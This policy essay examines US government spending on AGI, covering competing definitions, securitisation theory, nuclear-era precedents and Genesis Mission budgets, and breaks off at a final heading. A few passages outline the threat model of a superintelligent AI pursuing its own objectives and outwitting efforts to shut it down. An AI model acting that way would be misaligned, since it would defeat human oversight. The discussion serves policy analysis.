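# Government investment in advanced AI: existential stakes, benefits to firms, and effects on the pace of development

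## What it means for a state to invest in AI as a matter of survival

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with machines that do tasks for which people need intelligence, such as translating a letter or writing a program. Private companies build the strongest systems. The few that train the most capable general models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. Governments used to keep some distance from this work, funding university research and occasionally buying the technology. Officials, especially in Washington, now say their country's survival may depend on advanced AI. When President Donald Trump signed a set of AI orders in July 2025, he declared it US policy to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in the technology, according to GovCIO Media's *Trump AI Orders Call for Speed in Building Infrastructure*.

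A government that wants the best AI has to get most of it from these firms, or at least through them. The firms may therefore profit from the government's alarm whether or not that alarm is justified, and how they use government support affects everyone else.

### AGI, superintelligence and compute

The goal of this investment is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary a good deal. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and proposes to measure it with the test batteries psychologists give to people. OpenAI's mission statement defines AGI in economic terms, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*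 (2025), which collects such definitions, also cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Gubrud's 1997 definition, included in the same paper, requires that the system be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind.

A state could fund "AGI" in one of these senses and end up with a system that doesn't meet the others. The term can also be defined very loosely. According to ModernAction, a site that summarises legislation, a US Senate bill for a Pentagon committee on AGI defines it as any system with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. A company could claim that potential for a product it already sells. Some researchers would rather drop the concept. *AI Must Embrace Specialization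 via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not meaningfully general, so matching it would not make a machine general either.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* recounts that the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any person at every intellectual activity. The article also cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that such systems could emerge within one to ten years. Others doubt that they are close.

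A US federal programme for "super intelligence" may now be paying for quite ordinary software. Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which covers whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence: machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives people have set. An AI weather forecaster would qualify. The meaning may change again, because the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition (IBTimes UK, *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"*, 2026).

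Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites that report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic, in 2025. A modern AI chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so one chip would need about three thousand years to complete such a run, and a hundred thousand chips would need about twelve days. Training on this scale takes buildings, power lines and a great deal of money. Governments can supply all of these, which is one reason officials treat compute as a national asset. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a House committee in April 2026, said that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI.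 However, a country can also compete by using AI across its economy.

### Two claims that share the word "existential"

Beall (2025) testified to the House select committee on China that the United States was in two AI races. One is with China for an economic, military and geopolitical edge. The other is the race toward superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time and its own creation, and he thought it "cannot be won – only survived". He used the word "existential" for both races.

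An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The latter includes futures in which people survive but never regain a say over what happens to them. The argument that AI poses such a risk starts from developers' inability to ensure that a system much more intelligent than they are will pursue the goals they intended. Such a system could also pursue its own objectives without a human decision, whereas using a nuclear weapon requires one. This contrast is central to the case made in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. If the system's objectives conflicted with human ones, and it could outwit the people trying to switch it off, the country that built it would be no safer than any other.

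In 2023 hundreds of technology leaders and AI specialists signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. TyN Magazine's *Policy makers should plan for superintelligent AI, even if it never happens* reproduces the statement. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong, cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the median AI researcher put the risk at around 10%. That figure summarizes opinions and can't be checked against past cases. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) includes both Scher's remarks and the dissent of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun considers the takeover scenario overblown and sees a greater danger in a few parties capturing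 control of AI and, through it, of the information people receive.

A strategic threat, by contrast, is the danger that a rival gains a decisive advantage over a state. With AI, this danger can come from the rival's systems working exactly as their makers intended. The losing state could no longer defend itself, or would have to live on the winner's terms. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) used "existential threat" in this sense when it described China and AI supremacy as a single issue and said that losing would mean a world dominated by communist China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had the same danger in mind in June 2026 when he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as reported in *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from the office of Senator Jim Banks.

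A person can hold either claim without the other. When a reporter asked Trump in September 2026 whether he was concerned about AI leading to human extinction, he said he was not, but that he was concerned about the position the United States would be in "if we don't win AI". Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, contrast that answer with warnings of perhaps a 10% chance that civilisation will end.

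A superintelligent system gives a rival power over other states only if the rival can control it. If nobody can, a state gains nothing by building it first. Emily Feng, a White House correspondent, says in NPR's *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (2026) that Chinese planning documents show a wish to develop AI and apply it fast, but that it is arguably not in China's interest to build a model that could turn on all of humanity. Uncertainty about control can still favor racing, because a government that thinks control is difficult but possible may prefer to take the risk itself rather than let a rival take it and collect the reward. Trump, in Feng's summary, argues more bluntly that China will build the technology first if America does not, however dangerous it may be.

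### One budget line, two defences

In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to combine the national laboratories' computers and scientific data into a single platform for AI-assisted research (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). The order starts from the premise that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" (reprinted in Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*, 2025). The strategic argument for spending public money on supercomputers is that larger machines bring faster discoveries and a longer lead over China.

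An official worried about extinction could ask for the same machines. Government scientists who want to study a dangerous model, or find out why models disobey instructions, need computers that don't belong to the company selling the model. The machines would cost the same, but one official would give most of the time on them to people making AI more capable, while the other would give it to people testing whether AI is safe, perhaps with the power to delay a release if the tests went badly.

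Politicians often combine the two defences. In *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, Harris (2025) supported a programme of data centres and clean power by recalling the vision she had set out at the first global summit on AI safety, then argued that this vision required the United States to remain the global leader. Congress also combined them in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which created a Pentagon committee on the future of AI. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee's work includes policies for adopting AI and analysis of the technology's risks and of what adversaries are building.

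Taken separately, the claims justify different budgets. Fear of extinction is a reason for caution, and so for funding safety research, independent testing and ways to verify that other countries are keeping to an agreement. Some people who hold this view want superintelligence banned outright. Fear of defeat is a reason for speed, and a government that considers technological primacy essential to national security can oppose any slowing of its own developers as strategically dangerous. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about the Trump administration.

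Beall recommended deregulation and acceleration in the commercial and military contest, together with a narrow dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence and possibly a treaty, if the two sides could verify it. He did not explain how a country could speed up in that contest while holding back on superintelligence when the same companies and chips serve both. Jim Mitre, a vice president at the research organisation RAND, described this difficulty in its *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). A state effort modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, makes sense if keeping the lead is the only aim, but it might spur China to race. A moratorium addresses the danger of a rogue AI but risks letting China pull ahead. Mitre advised against optimising for any single problem.

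### What the money looks like

Public investment in AI takes several forms, some of which barely register as spending:

- Research grants: the state pays for investigation, as with the assistance for a university-hosted AI institute in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 224 ("National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institute")*.
- State-owned compute: the government owns the machines and decides who uses them, as at the national laboratories.
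- Procurement: the government buys goods and services from firms; the Institute for Law & AI notes that Congress has required Pentagon-wide guidelines for buying AI models.
- Loans and guarantees: the state lends to a firm, or promises to repay the firm's lenders if it cannot. The Senate's AGI bill listed both as possible ways of paying for AGI work.
- Equity stakes: the state takes shares in a company and, with them, a part of its gains and losses.
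- Support in kind: the state provides land, power or permits. NTD's *Trump Releases AI Action Plan, Signs 3 Executive Orders* describes an order to speed up federal permits for data centres, which costs the treasury little and may be worth a lot to a builder.

A firm that wins a state contract gains directly, but other firms and sectors may also benefit from that spending. Economists call these indirect benefits spillovers. For example, a frontier developer may hire a researcher who trained at a publicly funded institute, and any company may train a model on a public dataset.

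Public money can also change how much firms themselves spend. Suppose companies spend $300 million a year on a line of research and the government adds $100 million. If the companies then raise their spending to $330 million, perhaps because public laboratories have made the early and riskiest discoveries for them, the public money has crowded in $30 million and total spending has risen by $130 million. If they cut their spending to $240 million, the public money has crowded out $60 million and the total has risen by only $40 million. Crowding out can happen because the state pays for work the firms would have done anyway, or because the state and firms are bidding for the same scarce engineers, chips and electricity, so some of the new money goes to higher prices instead of more research.

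### From perceived threat to the response of rivals

Scholars of international relations call it securitisation when officials perceive a threat and the public accepts that it justifies unusual measures. The government then spends money on AI. Some of this money benefits firms, through contracts or spillovers, and changes how quickly and how carefully they develop AI. Rival states respond, and their response becomes part of the threat that officials perceive when they next draw up a budget.

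Any link in this chain may fail. Alarm need not produce a coherent policy. *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, in The Straits Times, describes an administration in which some officials want stronger safety measures and others fear that regulation will stifle innovation. A subsidised firm may pay its shareholders more without developing anything faster. A rival may already be moving as fast as it can, and so be unable to speed up in response. Firms can also influence the perception of threat that starts the chain. Feng names Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, among the people Trump listens to on AI, and Huang, whose company's products run the technology, has pressed for developing it as fast as possible.

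Two questions about this chain remain open. The first is whether firms gain indirectly when a state pursues AGI, and if so, through which channels and what they give up in return. Economists have decades of evidence on public research and defence spending, but little of it concerns frontier AI. The second is whether state pursuit accelerates a dangerous race or stabilises it. A government that funds AI may push developers to hurry, but it may also gain the leverage to slow them down and the standing to negotiate with a rival that would never negotiate with a private company.

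## How fear of catastrophe or defeat becomes public money

Governments constantly hear warnings but fund action on very few of them. Whether a fear leads to public spending depends on who voices it, who has to believe it, and what those people are then willing to allow. Securitisation theory describes this process. Two American scares from the nuclear age are useful tests of the theory because the enemy's actual progress later became known.

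### Who has to be convinced

Securitization theory took its best-known form in a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. In the theory, someone with standing, typically a political leader or an official body, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value. If an audience accepts this, emergency measures become legitimate, such as secrecy, suspended rules or spending that would never get through an ordinary budget round. The thing under threat is usually the nation, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) note in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that scholars now apply the idea to anything from individuals to humanity as a whole.

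The theory requires only that the portrayal of a threat persuades people, whether or not the threat is real. One example in *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, is that George W. Bush convinced most Americans that Saddam Hussein had usable weapons of mass destruction.

The theory's weak point is its account of the audience. Buzan and his co-authors held that an issue becomes a security matter only once the audience accepts it as one, but they said little about how to recognise acceptance, except that the claim must resonate enough to make emergency measures possible. This is close to circular, because if the only sign of acceptance is that the measures happened, acceptance can't explain them.

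*'Securitization' revisited* discusses a study of the Iraq war by Paul Roe, which separates moral support from formal support. Tony Blair didn't have the British public behind him in 2003, but he won a vote in Parliament, which was enough to go to war. Similarly, a publicly funded programme needs the consent of whoever controls the funds, which may be a legislature or, if the programme is secret, a handful of people.

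### Why a rival loosens the purse more than a shared danger

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action against dangers to everyone. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) describes his earlier work as one of the first systematic attempts to connect thinking about security and existential risk. Sears studied "macrosecuritisation" in his doctoral dissertation, meaning securitisation in which humanity is the thing to protect.

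Sears argued that the great powers have to agree among themselves because there is no world government to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf or raise the money. Inside each of them, a story about protecting humanity competes with one about protecting the nation. If fear of the other side outweighs fear of the common danger, each power puts its own strength first and the collective effort fails. Sears thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups influenced the government and the public, and what leaders personally believed about the threat. His cases were the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, and AI since 2014.

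Governments also have an economic reason to spend more readily on staying ahead of a rival than on preventing human extinction. A country gets most of the benefit of staying ahead itself, but it shares the benefit of preventing extinction with eight billion people, most of whom paid nothing, so every government can hope that another one will pay. Defence ministries also already exist, with staff, suppliers and an annual budget, while no comparable body exists to protect humanity.

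The record fits Sears's pessimism reasonably well. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) concludes that none of the many attempts to securitise nuclear weapons or climate change for all of humanity has succeeded. That is a demanding standard, since governments have signed arms-control treaties and spent heavily on clean energy without declaring an emergency. But the biological weapons convention did not stop the Soviet Union from building the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Nixon had shut down the American programme in 1969, but Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat, as Belfield (2022) recounts in *Are you really in a race?*, an essay for people who work on AI.

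### The German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and told almost nobody for six years. But German scientists were the first to split a heavy atom, and by August 1939 he was more afraid of staying silent than of speaking out. He and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Franklin Roosevelt, who did not approve an atomic programme until October 1941, with Europe already at war. Spending then rose to about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 1944, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022).

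This looks like securitisation with a very small audience. Roosevelt and a few officials gave the formal support, and because the bomb was kept secret, nobody had to persuade the American public. The two-year delay also suggests that a warning from famous scientists was not enough by itself. Belfield doubts that the United States would have made the same effort, or any, outside a world war.

The race was largely imaginary. Hitler decided against a comparable programme in June 1942. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Belfield adds that Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading scientist, could not guarantee that fission would not ignite the atmosphere. Japan and the Soviet Union had no serious programme during the war. Belfield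 thinks the American project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and that the Soviets caught up so quickly, by 1949, because of what their spies took from it. The figure of a decade is a guess, but it is hard to dispute that the project made nuclear weapons arrive sooner.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that the scientists were right to push for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about the German effort, and Belfield agrees. What happened once they knew more is harder to defend. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned in late 1944, when it had become clear that Germany had no bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to do so, and he kept quiet about his reasons under threat of deportation. Germany surrendered in May 1945. In July, Szilard and some seventy colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused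 to surrender. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, stopped the petition from reaching Truman.

The war with Japan is the obvious reason work on the Manhattan Project continued. But one reader of Belfield's essay points out that people had also given years to the project, and that the original reason for it seems to have mattered less to them as the work neared completion. Another reader recalls a documentary in which scientists from the project describe feeling powerless to stop it. In his replies, Belfield suggests that ending a crash programme is probably harder than not starting one, because the spending gives people a stake in further spending. He cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, whose military and industrial backers had considerable lobbying power by the 1970s.

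### Four missiles

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. An American missile test failed that June and another in December. In November the Gaither Report, which a panel of experts had prepared for President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead in missiles. The Air Force and the CIA expected them to have several hundred by 1960 or 1961, possibly sooner, and thousands later in the decade. With that many they could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

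This time the scare reached a large audience. Anyone could read about Sputnik, and John F. Kennedy used the "missile gap" against the Republicans, although Belfield finds it unclear whether Kennedy believed in it. The scare about missiles also became a reason to fund space exploration, basic research and schooling. In 1958 the government set up NASA and the Pentagon research agency now known as DARPA, and Congress passed the National Defense Education Act.

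In June 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, all at one site. The United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The Army and Navy had doubted for years that the Soviets were ahead, but their superiors sidelined them. Officials classified the new estimate above Top Secret, so most people who believed in the missile gap couldn't find out that they were wrong. The American build-up didn't slow down after the estimate.

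The Manhattan Project and the missile gap are too few cases to show that governments usually overestimate their rivals, as Belfield acknowledges when a reader objects to his choice of examples. He offers a third, the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when the United States built more than 2,500 bombers against a predicted Soviet fleet of hundreds. The Soviets had 30 of the feared model in 1956. He also gives a counterexample, in which American analysts thought the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb and they took four years. In both the Manhattan Project and the missile gap, spending continued with little change after someone discovered that the belief used to justify it was false.

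### A Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on relations with China, published its annual report. The first of its 32 recommendations, by the government technology news site MeriTalk's count, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and acquire it. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

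The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) also makes two practical proposals. The first is that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Such a contract would be worth well beyond its face value to a firm that has to borrow for a data centre, because lenders can count on the income. The second is that the Secretary of Defense give parts of the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority under US defence-production rules. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders ahead of lower-rated and ordinary commercial ones. Because chips and electrical equipment are scarce, that priority could be worth as much as cash to firms inside the programme, but it would make every other customer wait longer.

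The Commission stressed partnership with private companies but gave no specific investment strategy, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the details were up to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contracts with industry.

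Kuiken argued for urgency, saying that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time and shouldn't wait for its intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. This is partly sensible, since those agencies did miss how close the Soviets were to a bomb. But it also removes the only check that could have corrected the scares of 1942 and 1957, because a failure to find evidence of a Chinese sprint would no longer count against the programme. Two years earlier, Belfield had drawn the opposite lesson, that nobody should back a sprint without high confidence that a rival was sprinting. He suggested watching for researchers who stop publishing, large movements of compute and government spending. Whether China is racing towards AGI remains disputed.

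When Axios asked Kuiken about humans losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, an answer that assumes somebody could control it.

Congress does not appear to have created the programme. In February 2025 the commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials, and Congress was busy with its budget bill. Smaller measures followed. The Pentagon committee on the future of AI has no mandate to build anything, and the Genesis Mission's stated purpose is scientific discovery. In the theory's terms, the Commission had enough standing to get everyone's attention, but the audience that controls the money gave it only part of what it asked for.

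### Apollo, or electricity

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, share the Commission's aim and reject its model. Chessen is a former diplomat at RAND, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They want something like Apollo, which was public, civilian and broad. Both historical programmes cost about 0.4% of GDP a year, they write, which would now be around $100 billion. (That was the level in the peak year, and neither programme sustained it throughout.)

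The Manhattan Project had one product, but AGI, if it arrives, would be useful in thousands of places, so Chessen and Martell expect the advantage to go to the country that applies it most widely. They would spend public money on helping small businesses adopt AI, research into methods that companies neglect, safety and security, shared data, and power stations. They also worry that a secret military AGI project could make the public distrust AI. By their count, nuclear power has caused 11 deaths in the United States in seventy years, yet it lost public trust, in part because people associated it with the bomb.

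Chessen and Martell's other objection is that a Manhattan-style race might suit China better, because it would depend on who can build data centres and power plants fastest, and China plans 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035. This is a good point against a narrow race, but it also applies to their own plan, which depends on a huge expansion of American electricity generation. It's also doubtful that a peaceful label would reassure Beijing much, since Apollo was itself a contest with the Soviet Union and Chessen and Martell want AGI to strengthen American national security. The label would probably matter more at home, where it would determine whether the money goes only to a few secret contractors or also to schools, hospitals and small firms.

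Some people expect a government takeover of AI whatever anyone recommends. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the national security state would absorb the leading AGI work within a few years. His comparison with the atomic bomb is questionable, because general-purpose AI may be more like electricity, steel, explosives or computing. Weapons depend on all of these, but no government ran a Manhattan Project for them. The armed forces buy them on the open market, often as one customer among many, and keep secret only the last few steps that turn them into a weapon. If AI is a similar input, a state can protect its military uses without owning the laboratories, as it protects the design of a bomber without owning the power grid.

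The comparison with electricity is also imperfect, because advanced AI may have bottlenecks that a state can guard, as a nuclear programme does in uranium enrichment. These would be the enormous clusters of chips needed for training and the finished model, which a thief could copy. This gives governments a reason to get involved in the security of AI companies that they never had with power companies, though they could do this through rules and contracts without taking ownership. A government that treats AI as an input like electricity is a wealthy customer for these firms, but it may take them over if it treats AI like a nuclear weapon.

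### Which threat officials cite

In public, the US administration appeals almost entirely to the fear of defeat. Trump's first AI order of his second term, in January 2025, was titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". According to a House Republican Policy Committee memo, the order was meant to undo Biden-era requirements that burdened developers. The AI Action Plan followed in July and aimed for faster innovation, more infrastructure and American leadership abroad. A federal report on science priorities in 2026, quoted by Eos, presented the Genesis Mission as AI for discovery "at a scale no other nation can match".

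Trump has been blunter about the fear of defeat. He has dismissed AI safety concerns as a hoax and warned that tougher restrictions would lose the race with China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* (2026). The accord he had just signed with AI executives relies on outside auditors and internal controls and contains no mandatory guardrails. The exceptional measure here is often to exempt companies from rules, as with the faster permits for data centres, whereas securitisation usually brings to mind a state taking extra powers over people.

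The previous administration used different language. President Biden's 2023 order on AI mostly used the language of risk rather than threat, according to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who analysed how 25 American texts by government bodies, technical organisations and the press treated AI as a security matter. In their distinction, writers who speak of threats name an adversary and call for urgent, exceptional action, while those who speak of risks describe harm that could arise in many ways, which leads to precautions and regulation. They also found a strong but not universal tendency among technical organisations to describe AI as a danger to humanity.

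The researchers labelled passages by topic and counted which labels occurred together. "Adversary" appeared with "militarisation" 18 times and with "regulation" once. "Catastrophic" appeared with "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarisation". These counts are small, and they give more weight to long documents, such as Aschenbrenner's very long essay. Still, the pattern is consistent with the two fears leading to different policies and so to different budgets.

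Some governments have openly cited the danger to humanity. Before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and said that in extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not commit them to any spending, roughly as Sears would have predicted.

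Speeches are imperfect evidence of motive, because officials give the reasons they expect an audience to accept and may have others. The White House also presents AI as a source of investment and scientific discoveries. A government that wanted the data centres for their economic benefits could still cite competition with China because that argument was the easiest to make in Congress.

### What the firms have to do with it

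Companies that would receive the money also help to spread the alarm. When the Commission recommended the AGI programme, Jacob Helberg was one of its members and also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the American military. According to ThePrint, he told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI" and that the United States had to take this extremely seriously. A contractor's adviser therefore had a say in the Commission's warnings to Congress, though that doesn't make him wrong about China.

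In 2009 the policy analyst Ben Hayes argued that arms and security companies lobby governments to treat more problems as security threats, then win the resulting contracts. Belfield gives this incentive as one reason to expect overestimates of an enemy. The warning about China is especially convenient for AI companies because they can use it to argue for contracts, power lines and permits, and against regulation.

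The 2023 statement warning of extinction from AI is harder to explain as lobbying. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and a company that tells the public its product might kill everyone invites strict rules. Cynics reply that the warning also advertises how powerful the product is, and that strict rules can hurt small competitors more than large firms that can afford to comply. But many researchers believed AI could cause extinction long before there was any government money to attract, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

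Sincere warnings can also serve a financial interest. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked on the missile gap at RAND in the late 1950s, when the Air Force paid for most of its research. The analysts at RAND believed their warnings, and the Air Force profited from them, but the Soviets had only four missiles. Ellsberg earned a high salary and said he would have done the work for nothing. He and a colleague didn't join the generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. Belfield quotes these memories at length because he recognises the mood among people who work on AI risk today.

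Gifts are weaker evidence that a firm believes its own warnings than actions that would hurt its business, such as supporting binding rules that would delay its products. In October 2026 technology companies promised the Genesis Mission $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. A company might give this much because it feared losing to China, or because it wanted more than 15 federal agencies to get used to its products. The Straits Times observes that it is unclear how the companies will set the computing capacity aside when paying customers already want more than they can get.

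## What governments spend, and how it compares with private spending

The announced cost of a government AI programme is often much larger than the sum that reaches a laboratory or supplier. In the United States, the president requests money, Congress may authorise a programme, a separate law appropriates funds for it, and the agency then obligates them by signing contracts or awards. Journalists can call the sum "spending" at any of these stages. The largest US government AI sums for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, are still requests, and Congress has shown little enthusiasm for how the administration wants to fund them.

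### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission began inside the Department of Energy and now involves more than 15 federal agencies, which bring problems and data to the department's shared research platform. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, has health records and the genetic data from its Million Veteran Program. The plan is to use the Energy Department's supercomputers to train models on this data to detect disease earlier.

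In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) calls this sum "Federal commitments" and lists contributions that include datasets and research facilities as well as research awards. Some of the $5 billion may therefore be the value of things the government already owned.

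Researchers can apply for much less money. In March the Energy Department offered $293 million to teams from national laboratories, universities and companies to apply AI to more than 20 national challenges, including nuclear energy and biotechnology. First-phase awards run from $500,000 to $750,000 and second-phase awards from $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

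The Department of Energy chose 278 projects for its Genesis Mission from more than 5,000 applications. The projects involve 342 institutions, including 16 national laboratories, according to the news agency ANI's *US DOE Unveils 278 AI-Driven Science Projects Under Genesis Mission* (2026). Applications came from all 50 states, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

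Some coverage merged the two announcements. The summary at the top of *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) presents the $5 billion as funding for the 278 projects. That would be about $18 million each, more than the largest award in the department's call. If every project had received the maximum first-phase award, the total would have been about $209 million. MeriTalk reported that in October the department announced another $159 million for 12 second-phase projects, or about $13 million each. The headline figure from the same White House event was more than $6 billion, but that included money from industry, universities and philanthropy, and $2.4 billion of it was the companies' pledge of AI tools and computing.

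Japan may be paying for part of the Genesis Mission. CoinGeek, a site that mostly covers digital currency, cites a report by the news agency UPI that the mission would have a $1 billion budget, with $500 million from the Japanese government. The $1 billion doesn't match any of the American figures, and it isn't clear what it covers, so the Japanese share is best treated as unconfirmed.

### Is the AI money additional?

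A programme is additional if it raises total spending above what the government would have spent without it. The Genesis Mission may not be additional, because the same administration wants to cut other research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic science at American universities, received about $8.8 billion in each of fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The president has requested $4.0 billion for 2027.

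The proposed $4.8 billion cut to NSF would nearly cancel the $5 billion commitment, even if all of that commitment were new money. The $293 million call and the $159 million from October total at most $452 million, less than a tenth of the cut. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that on the day of the July announcement, Kratsios, the official in charge of the programme, told a House committee that federal funding for scientific research as a whole would decline in 2027, which makes it hard to describe the programme as extra money for science.

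Congress may not accept this cut to NSF. The administration proposed a cut of similar size for 2026, but Congress kept NSF's budget at about $8.8 billion. If it does so again, most of the Genesis awards could well add to total research funding, unless the Energy Department took the money from its other research. If Congress accepts the cut, the awards will replace a small part of the lost funding, and will often go to different researchers.

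Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff at the White House science office under President Biden, told Liu that the $300 million was a good idea but that he worried about the cut. For decades, NSF funded research that helped produce what people now call AI, and he expects future advances to come partly from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists. An NSF representative replied that the two agencies' work was complementary. That is true, but it is also a reason one can't easily replace the other, since an award to apply AI to fusion energy doesn't support a mathematician whose work has no obvious use yet.

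There is little evidence that cuts are already slowing AI research. Liu quotes Eric Yu, a research scholar at the University of North Carolina, who said his computer science department had limited recruitment to three graduate research scholars for lack of funding. The limit began in 2024, before this administration took office, so the proposed cut can't be the cause.

Some of the substitution may be deliberate. Stan notes that Kratsios also released a report in July urging the government to redirect research money from universities to individual scientists and "AI-ready systems". Mother Jones, more harshly, accuses Trump of replacing established research institutions with companies that have curried favour with him. The companies' gifts to Genesis are mostly computing time and software, which are useful to a laboratory but can't be used to pay graduate students.

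### Chips for the intelligence agencies

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in May 2026 that the administration was asking Congress for $9 billion to give the intelligence agencies more computing power. Part of the money would pay for facilities to house Nvidia's Grace Blackwell "superchip", which needs a lot of electricity and specialised liquid cooling. The agencies use AI to sift intelligence, for example to find intercepted messages that analysts have overlooked.

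The administration was redirecting $800 million that Congress had already provided for other purposes, so that it could buy some computing capacity without waiting for Congress to approve new money. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, also authorised the National Security Agency to keep using an advanced model from Anthropic to work around the shortage of chips. Intelligence agencies lacked hardware for work they were already doing, and more money would only partly solve the problem because they were competing with every large technology company for the same chips.

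Only the $800 million can be counted as money already available, because it isn't publicly clear what Congress did with the $9 billion request. The Senate Intelligence Committee had reported its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) three days before the Inquirer's article, but an authorisation permits spending without providing the money. Congress's decision may stay secret because the government classifies the details of its intelligence budget.

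### The Pentagon's request and what Congress did with it

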